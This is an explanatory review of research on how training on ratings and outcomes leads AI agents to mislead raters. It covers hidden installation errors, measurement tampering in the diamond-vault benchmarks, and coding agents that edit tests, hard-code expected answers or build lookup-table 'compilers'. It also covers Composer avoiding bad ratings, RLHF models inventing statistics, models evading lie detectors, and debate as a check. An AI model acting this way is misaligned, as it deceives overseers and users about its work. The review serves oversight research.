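Liang and colleagues found that showing raters outcomes made a chatbot more honest, while Farquhar and colleagues found that rewarding outcomes taught agents to hack. Farquhar and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of steps involved. They argue that hindsight ratings can help with sycophancy, which takes one step, but bring back hacks that take several. They cite the frozen-model test as an example of this failure.

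That can't be the whole explanation, because in the frozen-model test the agent needed only one action of its own. The outcomes in the two sets of experiments may also have revealed different things. The comparison below is an inference from the published results, and neither team tested it.

| Experiment | What the outcome-based reward trains | Who produces the outcome | Does the outcome expose the unwanted behaviour? | Result |
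|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop: false claims about a required feature | One chat | A simulated customer and a simulator that doesn't see the chat | Yes | More honest chatbot |
| Shop: hidden cheaper dishwasher | One chat | The same | No, the machine works as required | Chatbot hid the option |
| Loans, frozen model decides | One summary | The frozen model | No, using nationality raises the score | Slanted summaries |
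| Loans, ordinary training | A summary and a decision | The agent | No, for the same reason | Slanted summaries |
| Coding, ordinary training | Tests and a program | The agent's program, run on the agent's tests | No, easy tests hide a bad program | Easy tests |
| Camera, ordinary training | Up to 50 moves | The agent | Not once a box blocks the camera | Blocked camera |

The number of steps doesn't separate the good results from the bad ones, since one-step tasks produced both. Who produces the outcome doesn't separate them either. The frozen model was independent of the agent's training, but the hack still occurred. In the shop, hindsight ratings helped even when the chatbot's own model served as the simulator. The exposure column does match the results. The dishwasher case is especially useful because it has the same shop, kind of rater and number of steps as the success.

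Farquhar and colleagues report a further example from the coding task, where their agent sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. This takes only one step and can't be detected from the test results. Only a penalty for long programs removed the incentive to do it.

Extra steps probably matter indirectly, by giving the agent time to change what the outcome exposes. The camera can see the hole until the agent uses several moves to block its view. An agent that had to pass someone else's tests couldn't have made them easier. In the loan and dishwasher cases, the agent needed no preparation because the outcome never contained the relevant fact.

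This match between exposure and results is weaker evidence than six rows might suggest. Liang and colleagues chose an outcome that would reveal the lie they were worried about, and Farquhar and colleagues built environments where hacking would earn more reward, so some of the pattern comes from how they designed the tasks. The dishwasher row comes from a single conversation. The two teams also used different models and different kinds of reward. Liang's team used a rater's comparison of two shops, while Farquhar's used an automatic score.

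A direct test would keep the shop and give the chatbot a longer job that includes handling the delivery. In one version, the researchers would tell the rater accurately what arrived. In the other, the rater would read the chatbot's own delivery report. Hindsight ratings should fail in both versions if the number of steps is the cause, but only in the second if exposure is the cause.

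## Outcomes seen through logs, cameras and tests

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was trained on people's ratings to grasp an object. The robot instead learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a successful grasp from the camera's position. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

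The raters had watched the outcome themselves, but on a flat video from a single angle. When raters see only part of what happened, an agent can get a good rating for a bad outcome by tampering with the record or, as the robot did, by finding a bad outcome that happens to look good in the record.

### How a trajectory looks to the rater

Lang and colleagues work out what training on such records rewards. Let G(s) be the true return of a trajectory s, meaning its total discounted reward. The rater sees only the record it leaves, o(s), and has a belief about what really happened. This belief gives a probability B(s′ | o(s)) to each trajectory s′ that might have left that record. The return as it looks to the rater is the average over this belief:

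G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) × G(s′)

The rater's choice between two records follows the usual logistic formula, with G_obs in place of G. Given enough comparisons, the reward model learns G_obs, so reinforcement learning trains the agent towards the behaviour that looks best on average, which may not be the best behaviour.

When G_obs is higher than G, the difference is the rater's *overestimation error*. When it is lower, the difference is the *underestimation error*. The paper uses these errors to define two ways an agent can go wrong, compared with an agent that truly does as well as possible:

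- *Deceptive inflation*: the agent looks better to the rater, and the average overestimation error is larger.
- *Overjustification*: the agent really does worse, and the average underestimation error is smaller. It gives up something valuable to keep the rater from thinking too little of it.

The paper's everyday example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Neither definition requires intent to deceive.

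Theorem 4.5 shows that these are the only two possibilities. Suppose that the same events always leave the same record, that the trained agent looks as good as possible but isn't truly optimal, and that a truly optimal agent wouldn't look as good. Then the trained agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the definitions, because for any agent

average G_obs = average G + average overestimation − average underestimation

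The trained agent has a higher G_obs than the optimal agent but a lower G. This difference must come from estimation errors, so the trained agent has either more overestimation (deceptive inflation) or less underestimation (overjustification) than the optimal agent.

### When hiding an error stops paying

The paper's software-installation example shows how suspicious a rater has to be before an agent stops hiding its errors. An assistant has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, which lets programs run on Nvidia's graphics chips. The drivers are worth 1 and CUDA is worth another 10. A failed CUDA installation is worth −5, or −5 − r if the assistant hides the error message, where r is how much the rater minds hidden errors.

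If CUDA fails and the log shows the error, the total is 1 − 5 = −4. If the assistant hides the error, the true total is −4 − r, but the log shows only that the drivers went in. It would look the same if the assistant had stopped after the drivers, which is worth 1. A rater who thinks the log hides a failure with probability p will therefore value it at

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−4 − r) = 1 − p × (5 + r)

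Hiding the error looks better than showing it as long as this is above −4, which means p < 5/(5 + r).

| How much the rater minds hidden errors (r) | Suspicion at which hiding stops paying |
|---|---|
| 0 | Never below 100% |
| 1 | 83% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 20 | 20% |
| 45 | 10% |

If a rater only slightly minds hidden errors, the assistant has a reason to disclose them only when the rater is more than 83% sure that an uneventful log hides a failure, and few people are that suspicious.

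More suspicion isn't always better, though. The next table compares two cases with r = 1. In the first, CUDA has a 50% chance of installing and the rater is 50% suspicious. In the second, CUDA has a 10% chance of installing and the rater is 90% suspicious.

| What the assistant does | True value (50%, 50%) | Value to the rater (50%, 50%) | True value (10%, 90%) | Value to the rater (10%, 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
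| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 | **1** | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA, shows errors | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Tries CUDA, hides errors | 3 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |

The bold figures mark the best choice in each column. In the first situation, the assistant should try to install CUDA and leave any errors visible, but training teaches it to hide them (deceptive inflation). In the second, CUDA will almost certainly fail, so the assistant should stop after installing the drivers. But the suspicious rater would take the silence for a hidden failure, so training teaches the assistant to attempt the installation anyway, to show that it isn't hiding anything (overjustification). When Lang and colleagues simulated the training, the assistant learned both behaviours.

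If the chance of installing CUDA successfully is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion in the rater produces the best behaviour. The agent hides errors when the rater is trusting and makes pointless attempts when the rater is suspicious.

Another of the paper's examples involves installing NumPy rather than CUDA. The installer normally logs only errors, so an empty log may mean that the installation worked. If NumPy has a 50% chance of installing successfully, a rater who is more than 30% confident that an empty log means success teaches the agent to skip the installation. A less confident rater teaches it to fill the log with details that the rater would prefer not to read. The agent never learns the best behaviour, which is to install the package without the extra detail.

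### What a complete view would guarantee

This problem would disappear if raters could see everything. Lang and colleagues' Proposition 3.1, taken from earlier work by Skalse and others, shows that with complete observation, unlimited comparisons reveal the true return of every trajectory up to an additive constant. If raters of known consistency prefer one trajectory 73% of the time, developers can use the logistic formula in reverse to calculate how far apart the two returns are. Adding the same constant to every return doesn't change which behaviour is best, so training on these ratings would lead to the right behaviour.

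This is a strong formal argument for showing raters more, but it applies only when raters have a complete and accurate view of the trajectory and their mistakes are random. It doesn't imply that slightly improving a poor record always helps.

Developers could instead try to correct for what raters can't see. If developers know what raters believe when they see each log, they can fit the reward model to those beliefs. This led to the best behaviour in three of four simulated cases where standard training went wrong. In the fourth, the feedback didn't contain enough information. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so raters' choices reveal only an average value for the two, and are compatible even with raters strongly preferring that errors be suppressed.

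Real developers also don't know exactly what their raters believe, and those beliefs can go out of date because training changes how often the agent hides errors. Ordinary raters are far from the ideal of a perfect reasoner who always knows how the agent behaves. Such a reasoner would make no error on average, however little they saw.

In the model, the record depends only on the state of the system, so the model covers an assistant that suppresses an error message but not one that writes its own report, such as "CUDA installed successfully".

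### More cameras around the diamond

A natural fix for the robot hand problem is to add a second camera, since a position that looks right from one angle will probably look wrong from another. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge* why a second camera may not be enough against a more capable system.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI controls the vault's defences, many of which are too complicated for people to understand. It has a predictor that forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge some of the forecasts, a model learns to predict their judgments, and the AI picks a sequence whose forecast they would like. Some sequences stop a thief. Others let the thief take the diamond and replace it with a fake, or put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera.

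The raters in the vault example see a simulated outcome, as they did in the television shop. But the shop's simulator determined whether the television had the required feature, while the vault's predictor forecasts only what the camera will show. If the AI plans to tamper with the camera, an accurate predictor will show the raters the doctored picture.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu favour having many independent sensors, including cameras that watch each other, but they don't want to depend on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated system might fool them all and we'd find out whether it can only by trying. They also think something has gone badly wrong if people have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that is supposed to guard it.

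The number of sensors matters less than whether the agent must deceive each one separately. If faking one camera's picture takes as much work as catching a thief, then with two cameras, catching the thief is easier than faking both pictures. But if all the cameras send their pictures through one computer that the agent can alter, adding more cameras doesn't help.

The researchers instead suggest training a *reporter*, an added part of the model that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" To forecast a doctored picture correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the fact that someone will doctor it, and the reporter could use that information. People can train the reporter on simple cases where they know the answer, and hope that it stays accurate in cases they can't follow.

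Training might not produce a reporter that says what the predictor represents as true, because two different reporters would give the same answers in training. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor represents as true, while a *human simulator* reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when people need the reporter. If the people who label the training data sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator matches the labels better because it reproduces those mistakes.

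*ELK prize results*, Alignment Research Center's report on the entries to a contest on this problem, describes one response. It uses pairs of worlds with identical video, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator must answer the same way in both, so the proposal is to reward reporters whose answers depend on what is actually happening.

### Looking for signs of tampering

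Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) made the vault scenario testable in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They define *measurement tampering* as interfering with several measurements at once to make it look as if the agent achieved the desired outcome when it didn't.

In one of their four datasets, the vault is a list in a short Python program, and the diamond is an object in that list. A "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code. Three measurements then check whether the vault contains something as shiny as a diamond, whether it contains something as hard as one, and whether its printed description mentions one. In one example, the robber takes the diamond, but the vault also contains an equally hard rock, and the protector has rewritten the functions that report shine and contents. All three measurements wrongly indicate that the diamond is safe. In other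 programs, a single action replaces the whole vault with a fake designed to pass the checks.

Another dataset contains stories about an AI that has to make a certain profit. An auditor looks at the bank's website, phones the bank and analyses the transactions. In some stories the AI earns the money, and in others it plans to forge the website and the transaction records. The question in a third dataset is whether a program is correct or only passes the tests it was given. A fourth dataset uses an artificial text-editing task.

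The researchers trained language models to predict the measurements, then tried to determine from the models whether the good outcome was real. They had reliable answers only for simple cases. A detector's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

One of the more successful methods uses cases where the measurements disagree. If two sensors report a diamond and the third doesn't, something has probably interfered with them, so developers can use such cases to train a detector to recognize interference. This is another reason to have several sensors, because even if an agent can fool all of them, its less successful attempts may leave evidence.

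This method did best on the profit stories but was still far from perfect. On the Python vault, four methods beat the simple baselines, though the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a detector trained on the true answers. None helped much with the programs that passed their tests, where the simple baselines did better than most of the other methods. That is discouraging because Roger and colleagues consider this dataset the closest to a problem developers will soon face. However, the language models had difficulty even predicting which tests would pass, and the researchers created the tampering themselves rather than training an agent to tamper.

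Later results are mixed. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed looking inside the model for signs that an ordinary-looking prediction has an unusual cause. EleutherAI, a research group, tried a related approach on models it had trained to answer accurately if a prompt began with "Alice" and to use an unreliable rule if it began with "Bob". A simple detector distinguished the two cases with an average score of 0.95. But when EleutherAI switched from Mistral 7B to Llama 3.1 8B, the detector did much worse on everything except arithmetic, and the group called the results discouraging. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reported a method that can detect several kinds of unusual behaviour, including hidden behaviour that only certain inputs trigger.

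Using such a detector in training could also teach the agent to evade it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a method for detecting from a model's internals whether it is withholding information. When the researchers trained a model to evade the method, the signal for withheld facts fell to the level for facts the model hadn't learned, although the model still contained the withheld facts.

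### Coding agents that pass the tests

Raters of coding agents use automated tests more than any other record. The agent in the MONA experiments wrote its own easy tests, but agents can also get around tests that somebody else wrote.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much tests overstate the quality of an agent's work. The researchers gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a small data-file reader to an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features and keep revising their programs to pass them. The researchers then ran hidden tests that combined the same features without adding requirements. They measured the overstatement as a gap: the share of visible tests a program passed minus the share of hidden tests it passed.

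Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but many of the programs failed the hidden ones. The gap between the visible and hidden pass rates grew with the size of the task. The largest gap was around 21 percentage points for tasks that take fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points for tasks that take more than 25,000. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had some.

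In the most blatant case, an agent had to write a compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that just looked up the answers. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The surrounding software picked the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests. The experiment involved no training, but choosing the version with the best visible score had an effect similar to training.

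Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, an agent built each feature separately and the features didn't work together. One database program passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its features didn't share the necessary information. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which studies how models learn to cheat on tests, rightly warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones doesn't by itself prove reward hacking. But if a developer relies on the visible score, the rating is equally wrong whether the agent cheated or built features that don't work together.

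In programming, adding visible tests is like adding cameras, and it gave mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database but grew by 25 points for the compiler. It hardly changed on several other tasks. More tests seem to help when the agent can do the work but has had no reason to, and much less when the work is too hard for it.

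Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, made cheating easier to identify. They altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the instructions, which they told agents to follow, so any agent that passed must have cheated. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, when the researchers had changed the expected result of one test. It passed only 2.9% of simpler, single-file problems.

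Some agents edited the tests despite being told not to. Others wrote code that detected a test and returned the expected answer, or redefined equality so that any comparison succeeded. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks. Making the tests read-only therefore helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but it also made agents worse at the original, solvable tasks.

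On the simpler problems with contradictory tests, strict instructions to stop and point out flawed tests also cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but cut the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, only from over 85% to 33%. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, letting agents stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Two other benchmarks give agents tasks that they can complete honestly or by taking shortcuts. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks where they could skip checks, find answers in nearby files or tamper with the scoring. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tested seven agents on machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts.

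| Test | How often agents cheated | What reduced it |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, one altered test in SWE-bench tasks | 76% of tasks for GPT-5 | Hiding the tests: nearly zero |
| Zhong and colleagues, contradictory tests in SWE-bench tasks | 54% of tasks for GPT-5 | Option to ask for help: 9% |
| Thaman | 0% to 13.9%, depending on the model | Making the environment harder to exploit: about 88% less cheating |
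| *BAITBENCH* | 57.1% of runs across seven agents | Prompts about valid methods: 6.2 percentage points less |

These rates vary widely partly because the tasks differ. An impossible test can't be passed honestly, and BAITBENCH puts a tempting shortcut in every task. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such evaluations, advises against combining results like these into a single rate. None of these rates measures how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

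Agents will exploit weaknesses in a record even when nobody is training them on that task. Earlier training may make this more likely. Thaman found an exploit rate of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version of the same model with further reinforcement learning. This compares only one pair of models, so it's suggestive at most.

The remedies that worked best limited what the agent could access. Blocking access to the tests or the scoring code doesn't change how much information raters get, but it makes that information more reliable. Hidden tests lose some of this reliability if developers use them as a training reward, because an agent can gradually learn from its scores what the tests check.

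### Training on what users do next

Some companies train their products on what users do after the agent acts, which gives them a lot of information about outcomes without asking anyone for a rating. For example, users probably found an edit useful if they kept it, and probably didn't if they sent an angry message.

The company behind the coding tool Cursor trains its model Composer on users' responses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes turning these responses into rewards and releasing an updated model as often as every five hours. When the company compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Both measures are probably close to what the training rewards, so these modest improvements are weaker evidence of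 better code than an independent check would be.

Composer also found a way to avoid bad ratings. It has to make a request in the correct format to read a file or run a command. The developers originally discarded examples with an invalid request, so Composer learned to make one when it was likely to fail at a task, and the failure never counted against it. The developers fixed this by treating invalid requests as failures.

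Composer's other trick was harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask the user clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Such questions are often useful, but nothing in the reward limited how often Composer asked them. The share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply if the developers hadn't noticed and changed the reward.

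In both cases, Composer affected which outcomes were recorded without falsifying any of them. This can happen with any signal that counts only completed work. If the television shop asked for ratings only from customers who bought something, its chatbot could improve its average rating by talking difficult customers out of buying.

An agent can attempt less without doing worse. Cursor had earlier used a similar method to train Tab, a model that suggests code as the user types. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If users had the same number of opportunities to see a suggestion, they accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to dismiss. Making no suggestion is a good choice for a tool that interrupts people, but doing nothing is not a good choice for an agent asked to fix a bug.

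Jackson and colleagues argue that training with real users makes reward hacking riskier for the developer but harder for the model to sustain. During live training, the model can exploit any part of the data collection. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, but users who need working software will complain, so each attempted hack reveals a problem to the developer.

This is plausible for failures that users notice, such as a model that keeps asking questions and never edits anything. It is less plausible for a security flaw that nobody finds for a year, because the flawed code stays in the project and counts as a success until then. The developers say they caught the drop in edits through their own monitoring, so they didn't rely on complaints alone even for a failure that users notice.

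They expect agents to work longer without supervision and users to respond less often. They think these responses will be clearer, because users will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. But finished work may also contain far more code than anyone can read, and then the user's response may depend mostly on whether the tests pass.

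## Reports and arguments written by the agent

An agent that finishes a job usually writes a report, such as "all tests pass" or "the television arrived on time and meets every requirement". Raters can learn a lot from such a report, because the agent can describe what it did and say where to find proof. But the agent can also choose every word to please the rater, without tampering with logs or cameras.

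Most experiments on this use questions with known answers instead of long tasks. A model gives an answer and argues for it, a person decides whether to believe it, and researchers count the person's mistakes.

### Learning to sound right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on human ratings, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes the model's wrong answers harder for people to spot.

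In the first of two tasks, a small Llama model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Raters saw the passage, the question, both answers and the argument, and had three minutes to pick the correct answer. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, which was too long for anyone to read properly in that time. In the second task, a small coding model wrote a program to solve a problem, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program on tests they wrote themselves. The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python, and they earned more for correct decisions.

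The researchers trained the reading model once against a reward model fitted to people's ratings of similar arguments and once against one fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena. The coding model earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This imitated the raters, who in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

| Change after training | Reading, specialised reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
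|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that raters accepted | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' decisions that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct than before training. With the specialised reward model, raters did worse than chance. They put in no less effort, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

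The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but did so more convincingly afterwards. In one answer about academic publishing, it made up economic statistics, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree. It also supported wrong answers with real excerpts from the passage, and raters had trouble with these even when they looked them up. Its arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves before training and were more consistent afterwards.

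The trained coding model wrote programs that were harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, yet its mistake was easier to find. The trained model had never seen the raters' tests, which were written after training ended, but it had learned what kinds of tests people tend to write.

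### A dispute about the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll make the main challenge to these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They argue that Wen and colleagues' training was unrealistic. They don't doubt that training on feedback can reward a model for misleading people, which Carroll had helped to show in experiments with simulated users.

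Chandna and colleagues found in the code for the reading task that the model received only the first few hundred tokens of each passage during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of these shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage, so they couldn't check the answer, and the model had little to gain from anything except sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

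They then repeated the version with the general reward model, using a newer Llama model and giving both models the full text. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had gone from about 52% to 50%. When they kept the newer model but removed the text, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They said that cutting off long texts is common in this kind of training, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates people who don't have time to read it. Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper mentioned neither choice.

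The critics repeated only one of the three training set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people. They also found cut-off text in roughly a third of the programming problems, but said they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the programming result. The experiments with people are therefore still good evidence that hurried raters accept polished arguments for wrong answers, but much weaker evidence that ordinary training produces such arguments.

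A later study with a model as the rater supports the general pattern. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one of Google's Gemini models on mathematics problems, while a weaker Gemini model read each solution and judged whether the answer was right. The trained model's reward kept rising after its accuracy had started to fall. Nobody has yet run a corrected version of the full experiment with people.

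### One adviser or two

A rater who hears one model's argument can also hear from a second model that is rewarded for refuting it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this method, called *debate*, in 2018. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, and that models trained to win debates would therefore learn to tell the truth.

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one of two answers. They assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, and the rater knows the assigned answer may be wrong. This setup imitates ordinary training on ratings but is deliberately pessimistic, since most models give the right answer more than half the time.

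*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science-fiction stories that the advisers could read and the raters couldn't. Most of the human advisers belonged to a university debating team. Advisers could reveal short excerpts, which software highlighted so that raters knew the words were in the story. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories, with GPT-4-Turbo as the adviser and a tool that marked each quotation as verified or unverified.

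Two later studies used questions on which people may already hold a view. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked about little-known scientific and technological developments, and made sure that about half of their raters started with a false belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Their advisers were copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

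The table gives the share of questions that human raters answered correctly. Guessing would get 50%.

| Experiment | Advisers | Without advice | One adviser | Two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Language models | Not shown | 60.0% | 70.1% |
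| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3% (one-adviser group), 41.3% (two-adviser group) | 48.8% | 57.6% |

Adding a second adviser raised raters' accuracy by about ten percentage points in most of these experiments. The exception is GPT-4 in 2023, which was bad at lying. Raters were right 87% of the time when it argued alone for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one, perhaps because its lies were easy to spot. The human advisers were better at lying and deceived their raters 40% of the time when they argued alone for a wrong answer.

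In Carro and colleagues' study, the improvement from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant. But judging by the percentages, the groups had only about 90 and 80 people, so the nine-point difference between the two final scores could be due to chance. When people in groups read a debate and then voted, with votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, but discussing the question after reading the debate did not add to accuracy.

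### What happens when the adviser gets more persuasive

For training, raters' accuracy matters less than how it changes as the agent learns to please them. Khan and colleagues imitated training by having a model write up to 32 versions of each argument and using the one that another model judged most persuasive. More persuasive arguments made model raters less accurate with one adviser but more accurate with two, because the adviser with the right answer gained more from the extra skill. Michael and colleagues saw the same pattern in human raters. With human advisers, who were more skilled than GPT-4, accuracy was lower when there was one adviser (74% versus 80%) and higher when there were two (84% versus 78%), although neither difference is large enough to rule out chance.

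A single adviser can use its extra skill to hide the relevant evidence. Michael and colleagues reviewed raters' mistakes and found that, in 52% of those made with a single adviser, the rater had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. Under debate, the most common problem, behind 46% of mistakes, was that the honest adviser hadn't used the evidence well. Such mistakes ought to become rarer as advisers improve.

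Real agents aren't assigned wrong answers, so Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen. It was right on 71–88% of questions, depending on the type of task. The raters, which were weaker models, accepted its answer about equally often when it was right and when it was wrong. Such a rater will look accurate because its adviser is usually right, but training on its ratings would reinforce the adviser's mistakes as strongly as its correct answers. When an opponent argued against the adviser, raters rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also more of the correct ones.

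Kenton, Janzer and colleagues then trained a model with debate. One copy solved the mathematics problem, and a second earned reward by convincing the rater that the solution was wrong. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training used the true answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling. But in early runs without a word limit, the critic learned to write long critiques and won almost every time, because the rater favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer stopped this. In a similar experiment, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that their critic learned to win with spurious objections. A critique is also evidence produced by an agent, so training can corrupt it in the same way as the report it criticises.

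### Lessons from political persuasion

The debate studies measure whether people find the right answer. Much larger experiments have measured how much a chatbot can change people's opinions and which techniques work best.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it to use a particular strategy made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual or using a larger model mattered less. The models persuaded people by packing the conversation with facts and figures. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

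This result suggests that people respond to the quantity of apparent evidence even when they have little chance to check it, as some of Wen and colleagues' raters did with the invented statistics. It doesn't mean that falsehoods persuade better than truths, because a model under pressure to supply more facts may run out of accurate ones. Lin and colleagues reported a compatible result in *Nature* the same month. Their chatbots changed some voters' views of candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, mainly by offering facts and evidence, some of it inaccurate.

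Political opinions differ from ratings in several ways. Political questions often have no correct answer, so someone whose opinion shifts by a few points hasn't necessarily made a mistake. A rater usually has a standard to apply, may have training and tools, and may lose pay or work by being wrong. These differences should make raters harder to sway. But people often hold firm political views, while a rater may have no opinion on whether a program is correct until the agent offers one. And a chatbot in these experiments talks to each person once, whereas an agent in training gets thousands of attempts to learn what persuades its raters.

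*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment closer to rating. People took a quiz and earned more for correct answers, while either another person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. Claude was more successful in both directions, even though the human persuaders were paid for success. So rewarding people for accuracy doesn't stop them from being misled, at least when they can't look anything up.

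### What raters can check for themselves

Khan and colleagues tested how much verified quotations help by giving model raters arguments alone, quotations alone or both. Raters were most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone, since an adviser defending the wrong answer could make up a version of the story in which that answer was right. The researchers kept the arguments in their experiments with people because they made the text more natural to read, but 81% of the human raters who answered a survey said they relied mostly on the quotations.

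Verified quotations may also explain why one untrustworthy adviser helped in some studies and not in others. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people's accuracy rose from 60% without advice to 78% with one adviser, even though the adviser was wrong half the time. Carro and colleagues' experiment had no shared text to quote from, and one adviser didn't help. The questions and the raters' starting beliefs also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

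But a genuine quotation proves only that the words are in the source. In Khan and colleagues' study, 74% of the mistakes human raters made with a single adviser involved a dishonest adviser that had withheld key evidence, often while quoting accurately. Raters asked for the missing passages but still couldn't tell which advisers were hiding something. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that model raters did best when they could read the whole article themselves, with no adviser choosing what to show them.

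Even the whole source doesn't help raters who lack the time to use it, and the people in Wen and colleagues' reading task lacked that time. The available evidence therefore supports a distinction between material that raters can check and material that only looks checkable.

| What the agent supplies | What the rater can establish | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| A bare claim or an unverified statistic | Only whether it sounds plausible | Invent it |
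| A verified quotation | That the source contains these words | Leave out the passage that contradicts them |
| A claim about a source the rater has but can't read in time | Whatever a quick search turns up | Count on most claims going unchecked |
| A program the rater can test | That it passes the chosen tests | Fit the program to the tests people usually choose |

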